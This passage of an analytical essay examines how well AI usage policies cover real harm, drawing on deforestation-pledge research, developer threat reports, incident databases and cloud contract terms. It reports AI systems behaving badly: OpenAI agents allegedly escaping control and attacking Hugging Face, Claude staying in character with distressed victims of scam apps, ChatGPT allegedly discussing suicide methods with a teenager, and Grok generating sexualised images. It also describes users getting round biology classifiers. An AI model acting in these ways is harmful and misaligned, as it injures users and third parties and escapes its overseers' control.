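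A policy's score on such a list measures the share of categories it covers, not the share of harm. The detailed AIR list contains 72 combinations of privacy violations with types of data, and 60 combinations of discriminatory acts with protected traits. Weighting all 314 categories equally would give these two subjects 42% of the score, whether or not they cause 42% of the harm. Covering more categories isn't always better, either. Some come from Chinese rules against things like "subverting state power", and the study describes the enforcement of such rules as censorship. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) later turned the taxonomy into a safety benchmark, which tests how models behave rather than what usage policies prohibit.

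More recent comparisons have the same difficulties. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) examined five developers' terms as of November 2025. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories in the paper's summary, while xAI's covered seven. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were marked as covering weapons or surveillance. However, the team started with Anthropic's terms because they were the most comprehensive, and took its categories from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic's full coverage is partly a result of the method.

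Coders can also disagree about the same sentence. Klyman counted Google's ban on tracking people without their consent as a restriction on surveillance. Davidson and colleagues also noticed the clause, but did not mark Google as restricting surveillance. Very broad headings hide the differences between policies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared five policies for downloadable models under the headings of harm, breach of law and deceit, and marked every policy as covering all three.

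Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came closer to measuring coverage because they started from harmful events. They asked whether companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm that then occurred. They sorted 1,901 incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked for matches in filings from before and after each incident. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. Researchers could match incidents to the prohibitions in usage policies in the same way, although this study examined warnings to investors rather than rules for users.

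They also checked how many matches luck could explain, because a company that mentions many risks, like a policy with many prohibitions, will match some incidents by chance. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents a thousand times. On the shuffled data, companies would have disclosed 29% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, before they happened, compared with 1% in the real data. An analyst could run the same test to see whether a policy's 88 prohibitions match the recorded harms any better than chance.

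### A precedent from cattle farming

These studies measure what documents mention, and none estimates how much harm a voluntary rule prevented. Research on deforestation has come closer to such an estimate, partly because satellites can record forest clearing. Many companies that buy beef, soy or palm oil have pledged not to buy from suppliers who clear forest. Like usage policies, these pledges are private rules that work by cutting off access to a market.

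*Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved* (Levy, Cammelli and colleagues, 2023) studied the most widespread and strongly implemented pledge in the Amazon cattle trade. It calculated the pledged companies' market share in different places between 2010 and 2018, and examined how deforestation varied with that share. It found that the pledge had reduced cattle-driven deforestation by 15% (±8 percentage points). If every company had adopted and implemented an effective pledge, the reduction could have been 51% (±28 points).

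The second estimate separates the effect of limited adoption from the limits of the rule itself. Wider adoption could have more than tripled the effect, but about half of the clearing would have continued even if every company had taken part. A developer could likewise ask how much harm a red line prevents where it applies, and how much it would prevent if it applied everywhere.

Other measures made the pledges' reach look greater. According to the University of Cambridge, the pledges covered 82% of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon, but they left out a large amount of the beef produced for Brazilians. An AI developer that reported the share of its business customers who had accepted its policy would similarly be leaving other users out of the total.

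With soy, the choice of total changed the result even more. *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness* (Gollnow, Cammelli, Carlson and Garrett, 2022) found that a pledge by soy traders had reduced direct deforestation for soy in the Amazon by 57% between 2006 and 2015. The University of Cambridge, announcing the same study, said the pledge had reduced tree clearance in the Brazilian Amazon by 1.6%. Both figures can be right, because little of the total clearance was directly for soy. Coverage uses total exposure as its denominator because a policy that deals very well with only one small harm should get a low score.

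High compliance can also make a policy look more effective than it is. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2018–2020 plantations linked to a pledge were clearing only about 0.5% of their 2000 forest cover a year for palm oil, down from an average of at least 7% a year between 2001 and 2012. Plantations without a pledge had improved just as much, so the pledges had made no measurable difference. Clearing had slowed because little forest was left, palm oil prices were low and the government had restricted new plantations.

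Critics suspect the same of a red line against something the Pentagon was not planning to do. The formula accounts for this, since a use that nobody would attempt has little exposure and so adds little to coverage. But exposure can change. Stigler and colleagues advised companies to keep their pledges because higher prices or weaker laws might bring the clearing back. A red line may likewise be worth having in case a future government wants to do what it prohibits.

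### Unknown volumes, vague bans and users who switch

Nobody has a full count of how often people misuse AI models or how much damage results. Public databases depend largely on news reports, which favour sudden and visible events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warned that slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report. These harms often come from uses that policies permit, so missing them makes a policy seem to cover a larger share of harm than it does. If ordinary conversation in the worked example caused 60 units of harm instead of 20, the full policy would cover 57% of the total, not 80%.

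Even where the total harm is known, it may be unclear how to divide it among the channels. Dividing it by traffic is risky because some channels may attract more harmful users than others. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues, 2022) found that traders often buy more than 40% of a commodity through middlemen, and that zero-deforestation pledges mostly don't cover the middlemen's own suppliers. It cited evidence that ranchers who sell cattle indirectly to slaughterhouses with such pledges are 1.42 times as likely to clear forest as those who sell directly. If harmful users of AI models also favour the channels where developers see least, those channels cause more harm than their traffic suggests.

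Vague bans make *P* uncertain. All 30 policies in Klyman's study prohibited unlawful content, so one could argue that every one of them covers all illegal uses. A policy might name fraud and hacking but address surveillance and targeting only through a general clause about privacy and safety. In the worked example, that policy covers 40% of the harm if general clauses count for nothing, 60% if they count for half, as in the AIR study, and 80% if they count in full. Allmendinger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they loosened their matching. The share of incidents that companies had never disclosed fell from 50% with 24 types of risk to 42% with seven, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure.

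Coverage does not measure how much harmless work a policy forbids, and a vague ban may forbid a great deal. A policy that prohibited every use of a model would score 100% on paper. Meta's rules for Llama 2 prohibited uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of heavy machinery. Klyman pointed out that this could plausibly prohibit a robotics company from using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. A high score therefore needs to be read alongside an estimate of the useful work that the rules prohibit.

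Finally, banning a user may not prevent the harm, because someone Anthropic bans can try Gemini or download a model that nobody monitors. Levy (2022), in *Can companies end deforestation?*, found similar evasion among cattle ranchers in the Brazilian state of Pará. Ranchers who sold directly to pledged companies and then cleared forest were significantly more likely than other direct suppliers to switch to selling through a middleman, and their cattle could still end up in the same slaughterhouse.

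In the example, the enforced coverage of 16.75% is therefore an upper limit on the share of harm that enforcement prevents. If the users responsible for 60% of that harm do the same damage with another model, enforcement prevents only 6.7% of the total. Switching will probably matter less for uses that require a leading model or a secure government network than for phishing emails, which many models can write.

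### Reporting a range

With so many uncertain inputs, a single percentage would look more precise than it is. Levy and colleagues estimated that the pledge cut clearing by 7% to 23%, and that universal adoption would have cut it by 23% to 79%. These ranges are wide, but they still support the conclusions that the pledge did some good and that even universal adoption would have left at least a fifth of the clearing.

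An analyst can do something similar for a usage policy by choosing a low and a high value for each uncertain input and recalculating the share. The table shows the results for the worked example when only the inputs named in the last column change.

| Version of coverage | Main estimate | Range | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline red lines | 10% | 4–20% | The lines reach between 10% and 50% of surveillance and targeting |
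| Headline red lines, with tenfold weight | 53% | 29–71% | The same |
| Full policy | 80% | 57–89% | Ordinary conversation causes between 10 and 60 units of harm |
| Binding rules | 57.5% | 27.5–80% | Low: no flow-down to cloud customers. High: no government exception |
| Enforced rules | 16.75% | 8–29% | Enforcement stops 25–75% of harm from direct breaches, 10–40% in clouds and 0–30% in government |

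Enforced coverage falls to about 4% if every input in the last three rows is set to its worst value, and rises to 40% if every one is set to its best. Those extremes are unlikely because all the errors would have to go in the same direction. A more realistic range comes from drawing each input at random between its limits thousands of times and reporting the middle 90% of the results. The draws should account for correlated inputs. For example, a cloud provider that passes on the developer's rules is probably also more willing to help enforce them.

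The ranges show which conclusions can be trusted. In the example, enforcement stops less than half of the harm for any values in the ranges. Whether the headline red lines cover most of the harm depends almost entirely on the severity weight, so anyone who makes a claim either way should state the weight they used.

Cases with missing information should be counted separately. When Stigler and colleagues could not trace a plantation to a buyer, they recorded it as unlinked instead of assuming that no pledge applied. Their results also depended on which company they counted. Pledges covered 46% of the plantations they could trace if they went by who owned the mill, and 86% if they went by who bought the oil. If nobody outside the companies in the worked example knew whether cloud customers had to follow the developer's rules, the correct result would be that the rules bind 27.5% of the exposure,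 do not bind 42.5%, and may or may not bind the remaining 30%.

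## Whether the prohibited uses are the ones that cause harm

Outside government, the headline red lines cover almost none of the documented harm. People have used AI models to defraud, hack and deceive others, and some have come to harm in their own conversations with a chatbot, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a red line on any of this. The companies' full policies cover fraud and hacking much better, but are weaker on harm to users and harm caused by faults in the product itself.

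### Misuse that developers have caught

Developers publish threat reports about operations they have found and stopped. Four that OpenAI published in 2026 describe twelve operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, from February, covers seven: four influence campaigns, two scams, and a set of accounts, probably in China, that drafted suspicious emails to US officials and policy analysts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* added two influence campaigns in June. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* added one in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added two in October.

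Anthropic's publications give more space to hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in the year to March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of misuse over the previous nine months, including scams, influence campaigns and biology.

Each company decides what to investigate and what to publish, so the published cases don't show that propagandists prefer ChatGPT or that hackers prefer Claude. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical ones, and Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they knew enough about them to classify what the users did. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found most of these cases, though a tip from OpenAI led the company to a campaign in Kenya.

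The clearest evidence of harm comes from hacking. Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A separate operator with suspected ties to Russian intelligence stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

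Nobody has quantified these victims' losses. Guru and colleagues scored each of the accounts they studied for risk from 0 to 100, and the share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. But the score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, so a user who writes working malware and never releases it can still score highly. The score is reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but its rise doesn't show that damage rose by the same amount, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the users were preparing attacks. Of the 832, 560 developed malware, while only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

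Fraud reached ordinary people more directly. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write as most of the people on them. Anthropic found that in two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and the apps charged users for further messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, so no single conversation revealed the deception. Some users told a persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. Anthropic's usage policy forbids scams and bots that claim to be human, so its written rules cover all of this harm.

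Both of OpenAI's scam cases very likely originated in Cambodia. One was a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men, which was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. One of its letters demanded about $12,000 to correct an invented data error. The other group posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT as evidence of the losses, and could not verify their figures.

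Exposure counts only the harm that the model adds, which may be much less than the total. OpenAI thought paid advertisements were a major way the dating scam reached its victims. It also found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts posting them were more popular. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

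Influence campaigns are the only kind of misuse for which both companies regularly publish impact ratings. They use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 is for activity that stays on one platform and never spreads beyond its own network. According to Anthropic, a rating above 3 requires evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

| Campaign | Developer | What investigators saw | Rating |
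|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic | No reach beyond fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| Two Chinese campaigns, against US data centres and against US tariffs | OpenAI | Little genuine engagement | 1 and 2 |
| Election-manipulation service in Malaysia | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake accounts, no sign of reaching real communities | 2 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | At least 300 false stories, with matching videos on three platforms | 3 |
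| Fake journalists writing about the US–Iran war | OpenAI | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, few reactions | 4 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | OpenAI | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The last two come from OpenAI's October report and are the first the company has rated as high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The Russian group ran a supposed research centre under a fictitious director, Mia Clark, and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. The Iranian group used seven invented journalists to pitch articles to real publications, one of which had nearly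 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

The rating of 5 applies to the Russian campaign as a whole, and ChatGPT's part in it is hard to isolate. The group used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but the centre's unwitting staff produced much of what it published. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians also used the chatbot to update their bosses. OpenAI said that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. If a human scriptwriter could have provoked the same denials, the model added little harm even to the most successful campaign on the list.

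Developers can also have an interest in which campaigns they publicise. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was not a neutral party when it exposed a Chinese campaign against data centres, because it was raising money for them. However, OpenAI did not claim that foreigners were behind American opposition to data centres.

Every operation in these reports broke the developer's policy. This is little evidence that the policy covers the most harmful uses, because the investigators were looking for violations, and almost all the cases found that way will be prohibited uses. Finding harm from permitted uses requires a list of cases chosen because they caused harm, whether or not they broke the policy.

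### Incidents in the news

Incident databases are closer to such a list. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit, mostly news articles, and its editors group them by event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the world's news automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by severity and type of risk. Stanford University's AI Index found 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

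Coverage can't be measured directly as a share of these totals. Misuse by malicious people is only one of MIT's seven types of risk; others include discrimination and system failure. Some entries concern self-driving cars or faulty facial recognition, which are unrelated to what a chatbot's users are allowed to do.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu, Elasmar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at Google to isolate misuse. It sorted about 200 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024 by tactic, such as impersonation, and by goal. The goal was to influence public opinion in 27% of cases, to make money from content or services in 21%, and to commit fraud in 18%. Most cases needed little technical skill. Some deceptive uses, such as political campaigning with AI-generated material without disclosing it, did not clearly break any developer's terms. The data predate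 AI agents that could carry out most of a cyberattack, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

All of these collections share the press's bias towards sudden and visible events. Reporters can easily cover a faked video of a politician, but they may never hear about a romance scam if the victim is too ashamed to tell anyone. A database also normally counts an incident once, however many people it hurts. If it lists 90 faked images that each hurt one person and ten scams that each hurt a thousand, scams make up 10% of the incidents and 99% of the victims. An analyst who counted only incidents would greatly underestimate how much harm a ban on fraud could prevent.

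### When the user is the one at risk

The largest published figures on possible harm from permitted uses come from OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

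These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. But the numbers are so large that even a small effect would matter. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 1,200 people a week.

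Most of these users broke no rule. OpenAI forbids users from promoting or facilitating suicide, but not from telling ChatGPT that they feel suicidal, and it has no rule against becoming deluded or dependent. Usage policies can also apply to the wrong person. Anthropic's gives "soliciting methods" as an example of promoting or facilitating suicide, so a person in crisis who asks for a method breaks the same rule as someone who runs a website encouraging others to kill themselves.

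OpenAI relied on rules of this kind in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibited using ChatGPT under the age of 18 without a parent's consent, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

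The text prohibits this harm, but a ban on seeking help with suicide is supposed to protect the person who breaks it, and someone planning to die is unlikely to care about losing access to a chatbot. A ban on fraud, by contrast, protects people other than the swindler, who has some reason to fear losing the account. It is also doubtful that the suicide ban firmly binds a child, since California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

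The rule gives OpenAI grounds to intervene, but the model's replies probably matter far more. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. That improvement required no change to the rules for users. The formula for coverage should therefore credit a rule against self-harm only with the harm that enforcing it prevents, and count the rest as harm from permitted uses or from the developer's own conduct.

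Rules for businesses could do more. Anthropic's human-review requirement for medical advice also covers assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition. But the company exempts general wellness content, and a companion app that just chats with a lonely person every night doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. The closest prohibition covers products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions, but an app can encourage dependence without such techniques, by being pleasant and always available.

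### When the product is at fault

In the Grok scandal of early 2026, users broke rules, but xAI's own product made the sexualised images for them. People on the social network X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly. From a random sample of 20,000 images Grok had posted, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

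xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". The ban on sexualising children plainly applied. The other ban is less clear-cut, because the Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and xAI could argue that many of those were not pornographic. So even the share of the harm that the text prohibited is uncertain. Anthropic's rule against non-consensual intimate imagery also covers tools designed to produce it, which at least addresses the people who build such products.

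xAI controlled the model, and the same corporate group ran the network where the images appeared, so neither a missing contract nor a lack of visibility explains what happened. Elon Musk, who owned both, warned that users who made illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, but the supply fell because X changed the product. X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, then announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. While Grok fulfilled the requests, enforced coverage of this harm was close to zero, even though the developer fully controlled the channel.

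Some AI harms don't involve a user. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reported the state's allegation that OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, after the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings. A customer who did this would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules against compromising other people's systems, but a usage policy binds only customers, and here the developer was running the agents itself. An analyst who found the attack in an incident database and matched it to the ban on hacking would wrongly count it as covered.

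### Harms too rare to count

Developers can reasonably reply that past harms may be a poor guide to which harms matter most, because a single catastrophe could outweigh decades of fraud. A ban on biological weapons might then be the most valuable rule in a policy even if no incident ever falls under it.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the four years since, nobody is known to have caused a mass-casualty biological attack with a chatbot's help. If such attacks occurred independently at an average rate of 0.75 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). At the 95% confidence level, the absence of known attacks therefore rules out only rates above 0.75 a year, and nobody was predicting a rate that high.

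Biological attacks could account for most of the total harm even at a much lower rate. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people, and all the other harms of AI models together are as bad as 5,000 deaths a year. Both figures are invented. The biological risk would then make up more than half of the expected harm if the models added more than 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. The clean record rules out only rates at least 1,500 times higher than that.

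This reply could justify almost any ban, since anyone can imagine a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as trials of whether beginners do better at relevant laboratory tasks with a model's help, or records of near misses. Anthropic's September report, an early example of such records, describes five cases of researchers using Claude on viruses, venoms and toxins in ways that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that researchers linked to certain governments routinely evade its controls. It says they are not evidence of an imminent threat, and it does not allege that any of the scientists meant harm.

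In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. In another, a researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments but could use only Claude's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. The other three projects went ahead largely unhindered, partly because Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep known weapons away from novices, not to judge what an expert intends. One customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

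Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might not have broken any rule. Anthropic's policy forbids modifying or designing biological agents to make them deadlier or easier to spread, but these researchers described their work largely as a search for medicines. Most of the protection therefore comes from the classifiers and from checks on who the user is, rather than from the wording of the ban on biological weapons.

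The argument from catastrophe also supports the full policy more strongly than it supports the headline red lines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included biological weapons among the red lines it announced in the dispute with the Pentagon, though both prohibit them. The argument gives more support to the line on autonomous weapons, given Amodei's worry about a drone army with no soldiers who could refuse to serve. Anthropic has banned freelancers in Russia who used Claude on software for drones that could select human targets and detonate without a person's approval. It didn't need a red line to do so, because the freelancers had ordinary accounts, which are subject to the usual ban on weapons development.

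### Data that would settle the question

For common harms, the most useful evidence would be a random sample of all conversations. Reviewers would first record signs of harm, then check whether the user had broken a rule. Threat reports start from rule violations, so they contain no harm from permitted uses. Developers could classify the conversations automatically, without publishing anyone's messages, much as OpenAI must have done to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

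The sample would have to be large. Measuring the rate of something that affects 0.15% of users to within a tenth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 256,000 users. For something that affects one user in a million, it takes about 384 million. A developer with ChatGPT's audience could easily examine the smaller sample, but the larger one would include nearly half its weekly users. For anything rarer, laboratory trials, near misses and experts' estimates would have to replace sampling.

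Conversations also don't show what happened afterwards. Banks and police could ask fraud victims whether they had dealt with a chatbot, and developers could give investigators the account details that scammers paste into their prompts, so that claimed losses could be checked against real payments. To learn how much the model added to a scam operation's income, researchers could compare that income before and after a ban. If the operation was earning as much as before within a week, the ban did little except move the fraud to another model.

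Effects on mental health are harder to study, because nobody can ethically assign people in crisis to a less safe chatbot. But developers often release new safeguards gradually. If OpenAI introduced a better response to suicidal users in some regions a few weeks before others, and gave independent researchers the dates, the researchers could compare emergency admissions for self-harm between the two sets of regions. The effect might be too small to detect in a few weeks. Comparing several such releases would give a better estimate, and would measure harm that most usage policies don't mention.

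## Whether the rules bind customers of cloud providers, resellers and integrators

Businesses that rent Claude from Amazon or Google have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, because using Claude there means accepting a contract with Anthropic. Businesses that rent OpenAI's models from Microsoft accept Microsoft's rules instead. The rules are weakest for the people who use what those businesses build, since many of those people have never agreed to any developer's policy.

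Anthropic forbids tracking people's movements or messages without their consent, and building tools to do so. Suppose a company (the integrator) sells an app that reads the location history and messages on a phone, and a jealous husband (the end user) uses it to follow his wife. If the company used Anthropic's own API, it would be breaking its contract with Anthropic. But it could also get a model from a cloud provider or a reseller, or download one.

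### Claude on Amazon and Google Cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS sends the bills, but Anthropic is the seller of Claude. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, anyone who uses Claude there agrees to a version of Anthropic's terms dated August 18, 2025. Their main clause, which is the same in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for direct customers, is that the "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance" with the terms, which include the usage policy. "Users" means the customer's own customers and end users.

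The app company would therefore have a duty to Anthropic to comply, even though it pays Amazon. Anthropic could ask the company to verify its identity and explain what it does with Claude, and could suspend its access if the company or any of its users broke the policy. If the wife sued Anthropic over the tracking, the app company would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment.

As with direct customers, the penalty that matters for the company is losing access, because Anthropic would gain little by suing for its own losses. The terms send most disputes to private arbitration and exclude compensation for lost goodwill. They also cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, apart from the cost of claims by third parties.

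Google Cloud also applies Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude, unless the customer has another agreement with Anthropic. Before a customer can use a Fable or Mythos model there, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept a separate safety addendum. On either cloud, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers to obey the cloud provider's policies too, so the tracking app could break both Anthropic's rules and the provider's.

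For most models, Anthropic can't read what customers send to Claude on these clouds, so it may have the right to suspend the app company but not know what the app does. Amazon also sells a second version of the service, Claude Platform on AWS, which passes customers' requests to Anthropic for processing (AWS, 2026). The same usage policy applies to both versions, but Anthropic can see much more of what customers do on the second. An analyst measuring coverage should therefore count them as two channels, even though Amazon bills for both.

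### OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft rents out models through Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure, while Anthropic still operates Claude in Foundry (InfoQ, 2026). Customers pay for Claude through the Azure Marketplace, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

All customers of Microsoft's AI services must follow Microsoft's own Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct and its general acceptable use policy. Microsoft adds terms for certain models from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, but lists none for OpenAI. If the app company built its product on an OpenAI model from Azure, it would answer to Microsoft under Microsoft's code, and these terms would give OpenAI no right to enforce its own ban on unauthorized monitoring.

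A developer that sells through Azure can still have the right to enforce terms against customers. Microsoft's extra terms make xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs "third-party beneficiaries", so they can enforce those terms against a customer even though the customer's contract is with Microsoft. Mistral's terms lack this clause.

The arrangement for OpenAI's models may be no weaker. Microsoft may forbid the same uses, and because it runs the models, it can cut off a customer directly. OpenAI may also have a private agreement that requires Microsoft to police certain uses. Klyman noted that outsiders could not tell how much these partnerships changed developers' policies.

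The difference matters most where OpenAI has a rule that Microsoft lacks. For example, OpenAI's policy forbids any national security use that OpenAI has not approved. An Azure customer has to seek that approval only if Microsoft's terms, or a separate contract, require it. When OpenAI tightens its policy, its direct customers have to comply, but Azure customers may not have to.

A ban in Microsoft's code of conduct should count as much towards coverage as the same ban in OpenAI's policy, because both protect potential victims equally. But an analyst can't assume that OpenAI's published policy applies wherever people use its models, and would have to read Microsoft's code to find out what it forbids.

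### From the integrator to the end user

Anthropic states that its policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude. But a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, and the husband agreed to the app company's terms, perhaps without knowing that the app used Claude. Unless those terms include Anthropic's rules, tracking his wife breaks no agreement he made, though it may be illegal.

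Anthropic's commercial terms do not expressly require integrators to include the usage policy in their own contracts. They do require integrators to warn users that Claude's factual statements may be wrong. For its workplace plans, Anthropic also requires the customer to tell users that the usage policy applies to them.

Earlier terms for Google Cloud customers (Anthropic, 2024) required them to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their end users complied. The current terms make compliance by end users a condition of using Claude. This is stricter in one respect, since an integrator can no longer avoid suspension by showing that it tried to make its users comply, but the terms also no longer explicitly require it to try.

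Some developers ask for more, as the table shows. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells its models on Bedrock under its own terms.

| Model and cloud | What the customer must do about end users | Who can enforce the developer's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Users may use Claude only in line with Anthropic's policy; the customer risks suspension if they don't | Anthropic |
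| Cohere's models on Bedrock | A user's breach counts as the customer's own; the customer must report it and follow Cohere's instructions | Cohere |
| Black Forest Labs' models on Azure | Bind users to terms at least as protective and cut off anyone who breaks them | Microsoft and Black Forest Labs |
| Llama 3 and 4 on Azure | Not allow others to use the models for activities that risk death or injury, including military ones | Microsoft and Meta |
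| Mistral's models on Azure | Not permit others to break the law or Mistral's terms | Microsoft |

Of the terms on this list, only Black Forest Labs' are a *flow-down* in the full sense, because the customer "must bind the end users" through an enforceable agreement of its own. An older version of the AWS customer agreement similarly required customers to ensure that end users complied with Amazon's rules, and that their own contracts with those users were consistent with Amazon's.

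Integrators can also pass the rules on without being told to. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), a one-page list from a software company, refers users of the company's Claude features to Anthropic's policy. For features that run on OpenAI's models through Azure, it links to Microsoft's code of conduct, and for a testing feature that uses OpenAI directly, it names OpenAI's policy. Two people using OpenAI models in Optro's software can therefore be referred to different rules, and whether those rules bind them depends on their contract with Optro.

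A flow-down depends on the integrator's willingness to enforce it. A company that sells calendar software has good reason to remove a customer who uses it to stalk someone. The company in the example sells tracking, so it is unlikely to enforce a rule that would put it out of business. Anthropic then has to act against the integrator itself, which it can do because building the tool is also a breach. Enforcement is harder when an ordinary product has a few harmful users, because suspending the integrator would also cut off thousands of harmless ones. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend just part of a customer's access, but if all requests arrive through one account, it needs the integrator's help to identify which part to suspend.

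If the integrator is answerable for its end users, as with Claude, harm by those users should count towards *B*, the bound share in the coverage formula. But an analyst should report it separately from harm by people who accepted the rule themselves. On that reading, under Anthropic's terms the rules apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon and Google Cloud, which settles much of what the worked example left open about cloud customers.

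### One distributor, many policies

A cloud provider that sells models from several developers has to deal with several policies. In 2024 Klyman compared the policies of seven developers whose models AWS distributed against the list of 127 prohibited uses. Two policies counted as agreeing on a use if both named it or neither did. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six (AI21, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI) on fewer than 60% of the uses. Klyman concluded that AWS would need to enforce several substantially different policies.

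AWS would not solve the problem by applying Anthropic's rules to every model, even though Anthropic's list was the longest, with 69 prohibited uses. Cohere's list had 46. If the two policies agreed on at most 76 of the 127 uses, they disagreed on at least 51, so they shared no more than 32 prohibitions. At least 14 of Cohere's prohibitions were therefore missing from Anthropic's list. Two lists of those lengths drawn up at random would agree on about 49% of the uses, not far below what Klyman found.

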